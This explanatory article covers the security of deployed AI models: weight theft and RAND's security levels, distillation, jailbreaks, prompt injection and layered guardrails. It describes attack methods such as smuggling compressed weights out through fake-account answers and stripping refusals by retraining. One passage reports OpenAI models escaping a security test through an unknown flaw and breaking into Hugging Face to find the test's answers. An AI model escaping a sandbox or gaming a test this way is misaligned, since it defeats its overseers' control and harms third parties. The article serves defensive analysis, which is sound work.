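# Security of deployed AI models: protection from hacking, guardrails and open access

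## What there is to protect, and from whom

A deployed AI model is one that people outside its development team can use, through a service such as a chatbot or as a download. People have reasons to attack these models because they are expensive to build, can help with dangerous work as well as useful work, and in many cases now handle their users' email, files and code. Computer security and AI safety both study how to defend them. Computer security has dealt with intruders for decades, while AI safety is younger and began largely with the problem of accidents. The two fields share terms but sometimes use them with different meanings. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists harmonised terminology among AI security's main needs, based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts.

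### The parts of a deployed model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to protect them from theft, describes them as the parameters that encode "the core intelligence of an AI". The weights of today's leading models probably fill a file of several terabytes, according to the 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* by Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model and change it by training it further.

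Guardrails are measures meant to stop a model from helping with forbidden requests. A developer can build refusals into the weights by training the model on examples of good answers and rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. It can also add a classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Refusals trained into the weights are copied with the file, but anyone who can retrain the model can try to remove them. A classifier on the developer's servers is not in the file, so it does not restrict someone who steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

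The remaining part is the runtime, meaning everything around a model while it works: the software that runs it, its tools, permissions, memory and isolation. Chris Wright, chief technology officer of the software company Red Hat, points out that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) is a stack of software. Besides the model, it has a harness that connects the model to its tools, a sandbox that limits what the model can access, and controls on data. He argues that most of this is ordinary software engineering. Red Hat sells open-source software and Wright uses the point to argue for open models, but his description of agents doesn't depend on that argument. A model with no tools can only produce text, but if it has access to a mailbox and a file store, a bad answer can lead to a bad action.

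With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer and its hosts, and users reach the model only through a service. The developer sees the requests and can later add a classifier or ban a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own hardware, where the developer can't see the requests or take the weights back. Some developers also let customers retrain a hosted model through a fine-tuning service, which blurs the distinction. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "model control" for the ability to modify a model's parameters, and notes that attackers can get it through these services as well as from open weights.

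### Four kinds of attack

RAND compares a model's weights to a developer's crown jewels. An intruder or a disloyal employee could steal them by copying the file, which Toner calls "non-trivial but possible" because of its size. The thief would then have the model's capabilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

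A customer can copy a model without breaking in, by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, is common. Google distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and academics distil other people's models for research, mostly without complaint. It becomes an attack when a competitor does it in breach of the terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. The count and the attribution are Anthropic's own, and it competes with all three laboratories. Each request looked like any other customer's, but Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their volume and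 repetition across coordinated accounts.

Distillation also gives a rival less than stealing the model would. According to Toner, it supplies training data that lets the rival speed up or skip some stages of building its own model, but it cannot copy the original wholesale. She finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distill models, but no clear public evidence of how much it helps them.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the model's own user, who words one or more requests to get past the guardrails. If it works, the user gets an answer that the developer meant to withhold. Whether this harms anyone depends on how useful the answer is and what the user does with it. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests instead of just one.

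In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, document or email that a model later reads while working for someone else. The outsider may never use the model directly. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and its reading material through the same channel, so it can treat text that should only be data as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a visitor as though it were part of the program. They add that the victim is often the model's own user.

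The term "prompt injection" has more than one meaning. The NIST taxonomy has a "direct" prompt injection, which the user carries out, and an "indirect" one, which a third party carries out. The programmer Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Reserving "prompt injection" for the third-party attack is narrower than NIST's usage, but it lets "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" refer to attacks with different victims.

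| Attack | Who attacks | What they attack | Who is harmed | Whose permission is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | An intruder or insider | The file of weights | The developer, and possibly the public if the thief removes the guardrails | The developer's |
| Copying through outputs | A customer, often a rival under false names | The capabilities visible in the answers | The developer | The developer's, under its terms of service |
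| Jailbreaking | The model's own user | The guardrails | Possibly third parties, sometimes nobody | The developer's, unless it has agreed to a test |
| Prompt injection | An outsider | The model's behaviour while it works | Usually the user | The user's |

In practice, one attack can fall under more than one row. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused mostly China-based actors of jailbreaking American models to expose proprietary information and extract capabilities. In that account, which is a government accusation that has not been tested in court, jailbreaking is a means of copying. Attackers can also tamper with a model before its release, for example by planting material in its training data, but preventing that is part of developing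 a model rather than protecting one already in use.

### Security and safety

Security conventionally means keeping a system confidential, intact and available even when an adversary attacks it. Safety means limiting the harm, typically accidental, that a system does to people and its surroundings. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes safety as protecting the world from the system and security as protecting the system from attackers.

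*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses an example from network engineering to show why protection against accidents does not guarantee protection against deliberate attacks. A sender attaches to each message a short number calculated from its contents. If noise on the line garbles the message, the number no longer matches and the receiver notices. But someone who alters the message on purpose can recalculate the number and attach the new one, and the receiver notices nothing. Detecting that kind of change takes cryptography, which is a different set of tools.

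Safety and security also differ in how they can be measured. Engineers can estimate the rate of accidents from past data, but this works less well for attacks because attackers study the defences. Qi and colleagues observe that a failure that would happen by chance once in a million times can be triggered every time by an attacker who knows how. A low average failure rate is therefore decent evidence of safety but poor evidence of security, and when a developer publishes one, it is useful to check which of these it is claiming.

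Guardrails serve both safety and security. Many people ask a chatbot for something harmful because they are curious or upset, or have not thought it through, and a refusal is enough to prevent most of the harm. This is safety work, and Qi and colleagues credit trained refusals and filters with doing it reasonably well, even where they fail against determined attackers. (Test results vary widely with the guardrail and the effort put into breaking it.) Guardrails must also withstand people who are trying to break them, which is security work. Business rules involve the same overlap. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of a shop's assistant that must get approval for any refund above $50. The shop may lose the same amount whether a fraudster talks the assistant out of the rule or the assistant makes a mistake on its own.

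Sceptics of jailbreak research question whether a broken guardrail matters when no harm follows. They cite the user who gets a model to explain how to build a bomb, and say the explanation is too naive and impractical to be a hazard. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail is a property the system is supposed to have, so an adversary who can remove it has caused a security failure whatever the answer was worth. They are mostly concerned about the future: more capable models will give better answers, so defenders should learn to maintain guardrails while failures still do little harm. In 2024 that was a forecast, and it did not show that the models of the day posed the actual hazard sceptics were asking about. Later evidence has supported it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released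 in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons.

### Dual use and marginal risk

Two further ideas determine how much a guardrail should block. The first is dual use, which means that the same ability can serve legitimate and harmful ends. The standard example is finding flaws in software, which a company's engineers do to repair their code and attackers do to break in. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that defenders use AI tools to find the flaws before attackers do. An engineer and an attacker may well type identical requests, and a guardrail that checks only the request can't tell them apart.

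The other notion is marginal risk, the harm that a model or a jailbreak makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. Estimating it means comparing what a person could do with the model to what the same person could do with a search engine, a library and other available models. For biological weapons, the relevant person is the novice, since a trained virologist may need little help. The worry behind the 2025 safeguards was that models might greatly increase what novices could do. Tests neither confirmed this nor ruled it out, and the companies chose to act as a precaution.

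A related measure has since entered industry practice. Kumari's article *Explained* (November 2026) describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The scale rates a jailbreak partly by its "capability gain", the new or restricted capability it unlocks. This is close to marginal risk but not the same, because a capability that one company restricts may be freely available from another, in which case unlocking it adds little to what the attacker could already do.

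### Is it hacking?

In ordinary speech, hacking a system means getting into it, or making it do things, without permission from whoever is entitled to give it. Statutory definitions may differ. Four cases show how much the ordinary meaning covers.

A user who downloads an open-weight model and removes its guardrails on their own computer is not hacking, because they haven't broken into anything. They are running the system themselves, with a file the developer gave away. NIST's taxonomy nevertheless lists the technique as an attack, "fine-tuning circumvention", and groups it with other ways of defeating restrictions that a system's owner has imposed. The user may be breaking a licence. They may also be preparing to do something terrible, in which case the wrong lies in the preparation.

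A researcher who jailbreaks a closed model with the developer's permission may use the same prompts that a criminal would. Developers invite this as red teaming, which is structured testing by people who act like adversaries, and some pay outsiders for the flaws they find. Security professionals consider this authorised hacking, and it wrongs no one. However, a developer can permit tests only of its own service, and not of a customer assistant that a bank has built on the same model.

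The third case is harder. Most chatbots work under a system prompt, hidden instructions that the company places ahead of the user's messages, and a user may get the chatbot to reveal them. This is often easy. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60 per cent of such prompts for certain combinations of model and data. They class it as a breach of privacy, since the instructions can be a commercial secret. But the user has only asked questions, and the company's own product has answered them, so "hacking" seems too strong a word when the prompt is a page of instructions about tone and refund policy. The word fits better if the hidden text also contains other customers' records, because the same questions then expose people who never agreed to it. Companies should probably assume that a model may leak any text it is given.

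In the fourth case, hidden text in an email causes the assistant reading it for the user to send private files to a stranger. The stranger has taken control of a system working for someone else and obtained files they had no right to, without the user's consent and without guessing a password or touching the user's machine. Of the four cases, only this one is indisputably hacking. The comparison also supports a caution in Kumari's article that a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean a company has been hacked.

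These cases depend on whose system it is, who agreed and who loses, and very little on technique. They raise three questions. The first is what needs protection at all. Nobody can steal weights that the developer has published, but a person who uses an open-weight model to read email can still fall victim to prompt injection. The second is whether bypassing a guardrail is wrong in itself, given that a developer may ban one person for it and pay another. The third is who bears the burden. Toner warns that many of the measures companies might take against copying and misuse are likely to flag legitimate activity too. When a guardrail blocks a harmless request, which is called a false positive, the person who made the request loses out.

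## Whether model weights need protection from theft

The usual argument for guarding a closed model's weights has four premises:

1. The weights hold most of a model's value.
2. A thief can remove the guardrails.
3. Nobody can recall the copy.
4. The thief answers to no one.

If all four premises are true, a single theft permanently undoes every restriction the developer placed on the model, and preventing it is worth a lot of money and inconvenience. Some are stronger than others.

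### Testing the premises

RAND argues that model weights are valuable because producing them takes computing power, data and a long series of improvements to the method. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the way its parts fit together. RAND estimated in 2024 that the hardware would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the stolen file.

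Developers also have secret research knowledge behind their models, which is the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026). This knowledge is spread across source code, documents and the memories of staff, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. A rival that learns how a developer made its model can build the next one, whereas stolen weights provide only one finished model. The premise therefore holds for the model itself but less well for the developer's lead over its competitors. RAND's original study concentrated on weights partly because they form one very large file that few people need to read in full, which makes them easier to guard than ideas.

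*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) explains that a thief could remove a stolen model's guardrails by retraining it with little computing power. Methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, can eliminate refusals without reducing performance. No safety training of the time withstood them. Even if later training did, a thief could keep attacking the model in private with new methods, so a leak would be harmless only if the training could resist every future attack. This reasoning doesn't depend much on the techniques of 2024.

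Once model weights are stolen, the developer permanently loses control of that copy. The stolen model doesn't improve unless the thief can develop it further, while the developer goes on to release better ones. The harm from the theft depends on how long the stolen model remains more capable than the models anyone can download.

A developer cannot monitor how a thief uses the model privately, but some thieves are easier to hold accountable than others. A company that sold a service based on stolen weights would have customers and a legal address, so an owner who could prove the theft could sue. An intelligence agency or criminal gang that kept the model to itself would be much harder to hold accountable.

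### RAND's five security levels

To work out how much protection is enough, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from attacks on outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class of attacker a system could be expected to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

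| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | Weights stored only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews | None specified |
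| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on output built into hardware, encryption of weights while in use | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation except for production use | Eight |

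The levels reflect an attacker's effort as well as their skill. SL4 is meant to stop operations that the top states can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful they prioritise. The same agency can run both kinds of operation, so a developer may come to need SL5 just because its newest model is a more desirable target. Strength against one kind of attack also doesn't make up for weakness against another, since excellent network defences don't protect against a bribed employee.

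The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" because parts of it still had to be developed, and that achieving it would probably take help from the national security community.

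### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

Developers make their promises in safety frameworks, documents that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025 and note that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary. In an early policy quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, for example, Anthropic promised to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely for models at its third safety level, ASL-3. That level of protection corresponds roughly to SL3. RAND observed in 2024 that such frameworks often named the attackers a model should be secured against but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

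Outsiders have little evidence to check these promises against. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker acknowledged that none of this is publicly stated, so the estimate is at best an informed guess. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the field's most important needs, which suggests that auditors don't yet have an agreed method. (Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, as the paper discloses.) If the talk's estimate is about right, leading developers can keep out opportunists and some criminals, but a determined intelligence agency could probably get in.

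### How the main defences work

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights. An attacker needs only the least protected copy, and a research team can easily leave copies on machines that nobody is monitoring. According to RAND, many other controls depend on first moving all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems.

The next measure is to restrict what any one person can do. At SL3, sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, so an attacker who steals or buys one employee's credentials can't export the weights. Staff also work through software that lets them run experiments on the model but makes it hard to copy the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impossible. The number matters less when staff use this software,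 because people who can't easily copy the weights are less of a risk.

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and in transit, but the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine can then read them from memory. Confidential computing uses special hardware that decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. The owner can withhold the key until the hardware proves that it is running approved software. Attackers can still target the hardware itself, including through "side-channel" attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or electrical emissions.

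RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not yet ready for production. Two years later, the experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked implementing confidential computing fourth in importance and developing a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Apparently, most of the work on both had yet to be done.

### Upload limits and compression

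A developer can also limit how much data leaves its servers. Model weights are enormous compared with a chatbot's answers, so a connection just big enough for the answers should make theft very slow. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this defence. Some thought it incredibly useful and possible without much inconvenience to legitimate users, while others thought it ineffective and severely harmful to those users.

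*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for an attack on a model similar to GPT-4, assumed to have 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. In this scenario, the attacker has already taken over the server but can't carry anything out of the building. The developer limits outgoing traffic to what customers need and checks that it looks like ordinary answers. The attacker therefore opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them.

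Suppose the service has 100 million daily users, each of whom receives ten pages of text (240,000 bits). It sends out about 3 terabytes a day in total, so if a thief could use all of that traffic, a limit on the total would delay them by little more than a day. The inspection makes the difference, because it confines the thief to their own accounts and to data they can disguise. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker can run at most 200,000 accounts without being noticed and can hide data in a tenth of each answer. That comes to 0.6 gigabytes a day:

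3,600 gigabytes ÷ 0.6 gigabytes per day = 6,000 days

This is more than 16 years. If the developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of discovering the attack each day, the attacker has about one chance in 400 of finishing undetected.

However, the attacker can compress the file first. Developers often compress models up to about fourfold to run them more cheaply, but they need the result to work efficiently straight away. A thief can compress the model much further and repair the damage later by retraining it on their own computers. Brown and colleagues' method replaces small groups of weights with the nearest match from a short list of typical patterns, then approximates the remaining errors in the same way.

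They tested it on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model. When compressed roughly fourteenfold, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, the retrained model scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. At 0.58 bits it scored 48.4 per cent. Their calculation of theft times assumes even higher, 32-fold compression. The table applies both ratios to their other figures.

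| What an average user receives each day | Data smuggled out per day | No compression | Fourteenfold | 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 429 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 8 days | 4 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 6 days | 10 hours | 4 hours |

Upload limits work much better for a model that sends out only text, because images and sound take up far more data and give a thief more room to hide stolen weights. Brown and colleagues suggest generating images and sound on separate machines, so that the server holding the language model needs only a low-bandwidth connection.

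The evidence that large models can be compressed this far is weak. Qwen2-7B, nearly five times the size of the first model, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent on the same exam when compressed just over tenfold, although it received only a twentieth of the retraining. Brown and colleagues think larger models may compress better, because the numerical error in a Llama model with 70 billion weights stayed low at 160-fold compression. They did not test the compressed model's abilities, and the Llama model is far smaller than the one in their calculation.

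The daily chance of discovery is also an assumption. At 0.1 per cent, an attacker who steals a text-only model with fourteenfold compression succeeds about 65 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, the success rate falls to about 1 per cent. With one image per user, the theft takes only eight days and succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time even at the higher discovery rate. Better monitoring therefore helps most when the connection already has low bandwidth. Neither monitoring nor limiting bandwidth stops an insider who copies the weights to a storage device.

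Brown and colleagues also tested defences that alter the weights. Retraining a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Another defence keeps transforming the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, but an attacker can undo much of this by converting the pieces to a standard form. A hidden watermark recording where and when a copy was in use was more promising. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived ordinary retraining, although the researchers did not test it against deliberate removal. A watermark can't prevent theft, but it could help a developer prove that a company openly using the model had stolen it.

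### The record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably two: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks came from selected outsiders to whom the companies had given copies, not from hacking.

No confirmed theft of model weights seems to have become public in 2026 either. The most prominent break-in at an AI company that year was the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the attack exposed internal datasets and user credentials, and the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test and were looking for its answers.

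A lack of publicly reported thefts is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Skilled intruders often go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovered a theft might also keep quiet. Stolen weights from leading models are probably not circulating openly, since a public copy would be hard to hide, but a state could already have some.

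The Hugging Face attack also gives a reason to expect more capable attackers. OpenAI had isolated the test environment except for one route through which the models could install software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software controlling that route and used it to reach the internet. RAND's estimates of what each class of attacker can do date from 2024, before criminals could hope for help this capable. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly make attackers with fewer resources more capable. If he is right, defences that were adequate against criminals in 2024 will become inadequate.

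### Copying without a break-in

Even perfect security for the weights would not stop distillation. By 2026, developers' complaints about it had become a matter of government policy. In February, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation the same month.

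In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. According to CyberInsider, the agencies alleged that the companies had made millions of requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and taken billions of tokens from them since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

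China rejects the charge. Its foreign ministry called the White House's similar accusation in April "slander", according to an Ars Technica report relayed by 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft*. The US government, like the developers, has a stake in the accusations because it treats AI as a contest with China. The accusations may still be true, but a large number of requests is not enough to show that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

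The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports on a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios says that foreign companies can't replicate the full capabilities of American models through distillation, but can make similar models and sell them more cheaply. He adds that distillation lets them strip out the original's security protocols. A distilled copy shares one danger of stolen weights, because its maker decides what guardrails it has.

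Distillation is hard to block without affecting ordinary customers. One of RAND's SL3 measures limits the number of requests from a single set of credentials. But the campaigns Anthropic described averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily exceed. A developer has to spot coordinated accounts, and a rival can open new ones. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the U.S. government's plan will frighten Chinese laboratories.

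Distillation weakens the case for protecting weights against AI companies, because a company that can learn much of what it wants by posing as a customer has less reason to risk a break-in. This argument applies less to a criminal group that can't train its own model, or to a state that wants the original model's full capabilities. Distillation also requires continued access, so a developer that detects it can at least cut off that access.

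### Objections to heavy protection

Some critics point out that jailbreaking a model is easier than stealing it, since a person who wants one forbidden answer needs only a well-chosen prompt. Their point is a good reason not to spend on weight security to stop casual misuse while guardrails remain easy to bypass. As guardrails improve, theft becomes relatively more attractive. A developer can notice someone jailbreaking a hosted model, close the account and repair the guardrail, but a thief can retrain the model and run it without supervision for as long as they like. The critics' point is therefore a weak argument against protecting weights from states and organised groups that want lasting control of a model.

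Another objection is that open-weight models catch up within months, so an expensive secret soon becomes worthless. RAND partly agrees, since it sees no value in securing copies of a model that is already public. But security delays attackers' access until then, and if a model is good at finding software flaws, a few months can let defenders repair their systems first. The objection is strongest for criminals, for whom waiting for a free equivalent is usually cheaper than stealing the original. It is weaker for a state that values being ahead now, and for any capability that open-weight developers decide not to release. A secure data centre also protects later models, so the developer doesn't pay the full cost again for each few months of secrecy.

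The last objection is that strict security slows research. (Critics also say that guarded weights concentrate power in a few companies, which is part of the debate over open-weight models.) The SL4 and SL5 measures that RAND's experts found most controversial were those that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of that harm varied widely. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* quotes OpenAI as saying, after the Hugging Face attack, that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while it repaired the flaws. Those controls applied to how OpenAI configured its systems in general, not to weights in particular, and the statement included no figure for the delay.

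This objection carries little weight against SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of good practice that any large technology company should follow. SL3 is more demanding for researchers, although they can still work with the models through restricted interfaces. At SL4 and SL5 the burden is serious, and whether it is justified depends on whether a state would make stealing the model a priority. Developers can't wait until they are sure of that, because RAND expects some of the necessary changes, such as rethinking how data centres are built, to take years. This is one reason Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5. A developer that starts only once it has a model that a state would try hard to steal will have to run that model for years with weaker protection, or delay using it.

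## How much protection guardrails give

Stolen weights come without the classifiers that surrounded them, but most people who might misuse a model are ordinary customers who will never hold its weights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers people with legitimate access to a model who want its help in creating a biological threat. Developers try to stop them with refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, monitoring of accounts, and fixes after someone gets past these safeguards. It is hard to say how well this works. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, the field has no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare one company's with another's.

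### The layers, from the inside out

The innermost layer is refusal training. The model can use the whole conversation and can usually tell what the user wants, so it can refuse a dangerous request that contains no suspicious words. Developers also train models to rank the company's instructions above the user's and to reason about any conflict before answering. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) notes that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. But a model can't check whether someone who claims to be a toxicologist is one, and it normally has no record of what the same person asked from another account. The user also talks directly to the system that decides whether to refuse, and can keep trying to persuade it.

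A user who persuades the model to comply must still get past the classifiers around it, and a classifier that checks answers can catch a dangerous one even if the request looked innocent. Filters that check only text miss material the user has disguised, and they miss harm spread over several messages unless they also check the earlier conversation. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend two further kinds of monitor. One checks the model's hidden reasoning, where a decision to comply may appear before the answer does. The other checks its activations, the numbers inside the model as it computes an answer, which in many cases are harder to disguise than text. None of these monitors can establish who is asking or why, so they also block some legitimate work.

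Account monitoring can reveal patterns across many conversations. A classifier might treat a single question about a toxin as borderline, while a developer who looks at the account can see that it was the fortieth such question that week. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that, once OpenAI had improved the model behind ChatGPT, hundreds of people started putting questions to it about poisons and bioweapons. Specialists who later read some of the conversations reportedly judged part of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts, but only after ChatGPT had answered. A developer also can't see what a banned user does with another company's model, and may not recognise the same person under a new name.

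The last layer is repair. Once a developer learns of a bypass, it can adjust a classifier or retrain the model. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks of the cybersecurity guardrails on one of its models, Claude Fable 5, through the reporting platform HackerOne. Repairs seem to be frequent. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a refusal test on which models' scores change from day to day, which SecureBio takes as evidence that companies keep modifying their safeguards after release. But a repair can't undo answers the model has already given, and it may block only one version of an attack. Timm and colleagues reworked public jailbreaks for their tests instead of copying them, because companies patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, but the ideas behind those prompts often still work.

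### When layers fail together

Suppose an attack has to get past three layers, and each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets through all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Suppose instead that one technique defeats all three layers. Every attack that beats the first layer then beats the other two, so 10 per cent of attacks get through and the extra layers add nothing. Real systems probably fall between these two cases. If the second and third layers each miss half of the attacks that reach them, 2.5 per cent get through (10% × 50% × 50%), which is 25 times the 0.1 per cent for independent layers.

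Layers tend to fail together when they depend on the same information, as three filters would if they all read the visible text. This is a good reason to combine text filters with monitoring of reasoning, activations and accounts. It also means that testing each layer separately and multiplying the results doesn't give the strength of the whole system.

Outsiders can rarely test each safeguard separately. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, by the biology software company LatchBio, acknowledges that an earlier test by the company could not separate the effect of commercial classifiers from that of other safeguards, because the providers keep their systems closed. Most outside tests therefore measure all the safeguards together, which is also how an attacker faces them.

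### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

The most direct comparison so far is FAR.AI's, published in July 2026. It covered four closed models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it used the results to promote its own minimum standard for guardrails.

Timm and colleagues drew up 360 attacker goals, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are requests for technical details with little or no legitimate use, and the other half are openly stated harmful aims. The researchers then collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, most from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software put together 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

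Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight goals per field. Attacks that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 more, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to the full 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the goals in one field, so an attack that worked on cyber requests could qualify even if it was useless for chemistry.

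| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The expert column is more alarming. The red-teamer designed 500 attacks without tailoring them to Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet 77 per cent were universal jailbreaks in at least one field for Grok 4.5, and 46 per cent were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal jailbreaks for the other two models.

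FAR.AI's publications give different numbers for this test. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026), lists 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals combine the results of the two searches (63 + 385 and 18 + 231), which the paper reports separately. The blog post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives only "hundreds", which fits either way of counting.

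The blog post also puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber at $24, less than half the $58 for the model as a whole. The figure for a single field can be lower because the overall figure counts an attack only once, even if it works in several fields. An appendix to the paper puts the cyber cost at $206, using a stricter method in which the attacker pays to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable and near-identical jailbreaks count as one idea. All these figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are best read as a ranking rather than as market prices.

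The blog post claims that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". This contradicts the paper, which reports that the researchers found no universal jailbreak for that model in biology with either search. The appendix also lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at more than $14,200 in biology. Biology, the field that worries developers most, was therefore better protected than the headline figures suggest, even at the two companies that did badly.

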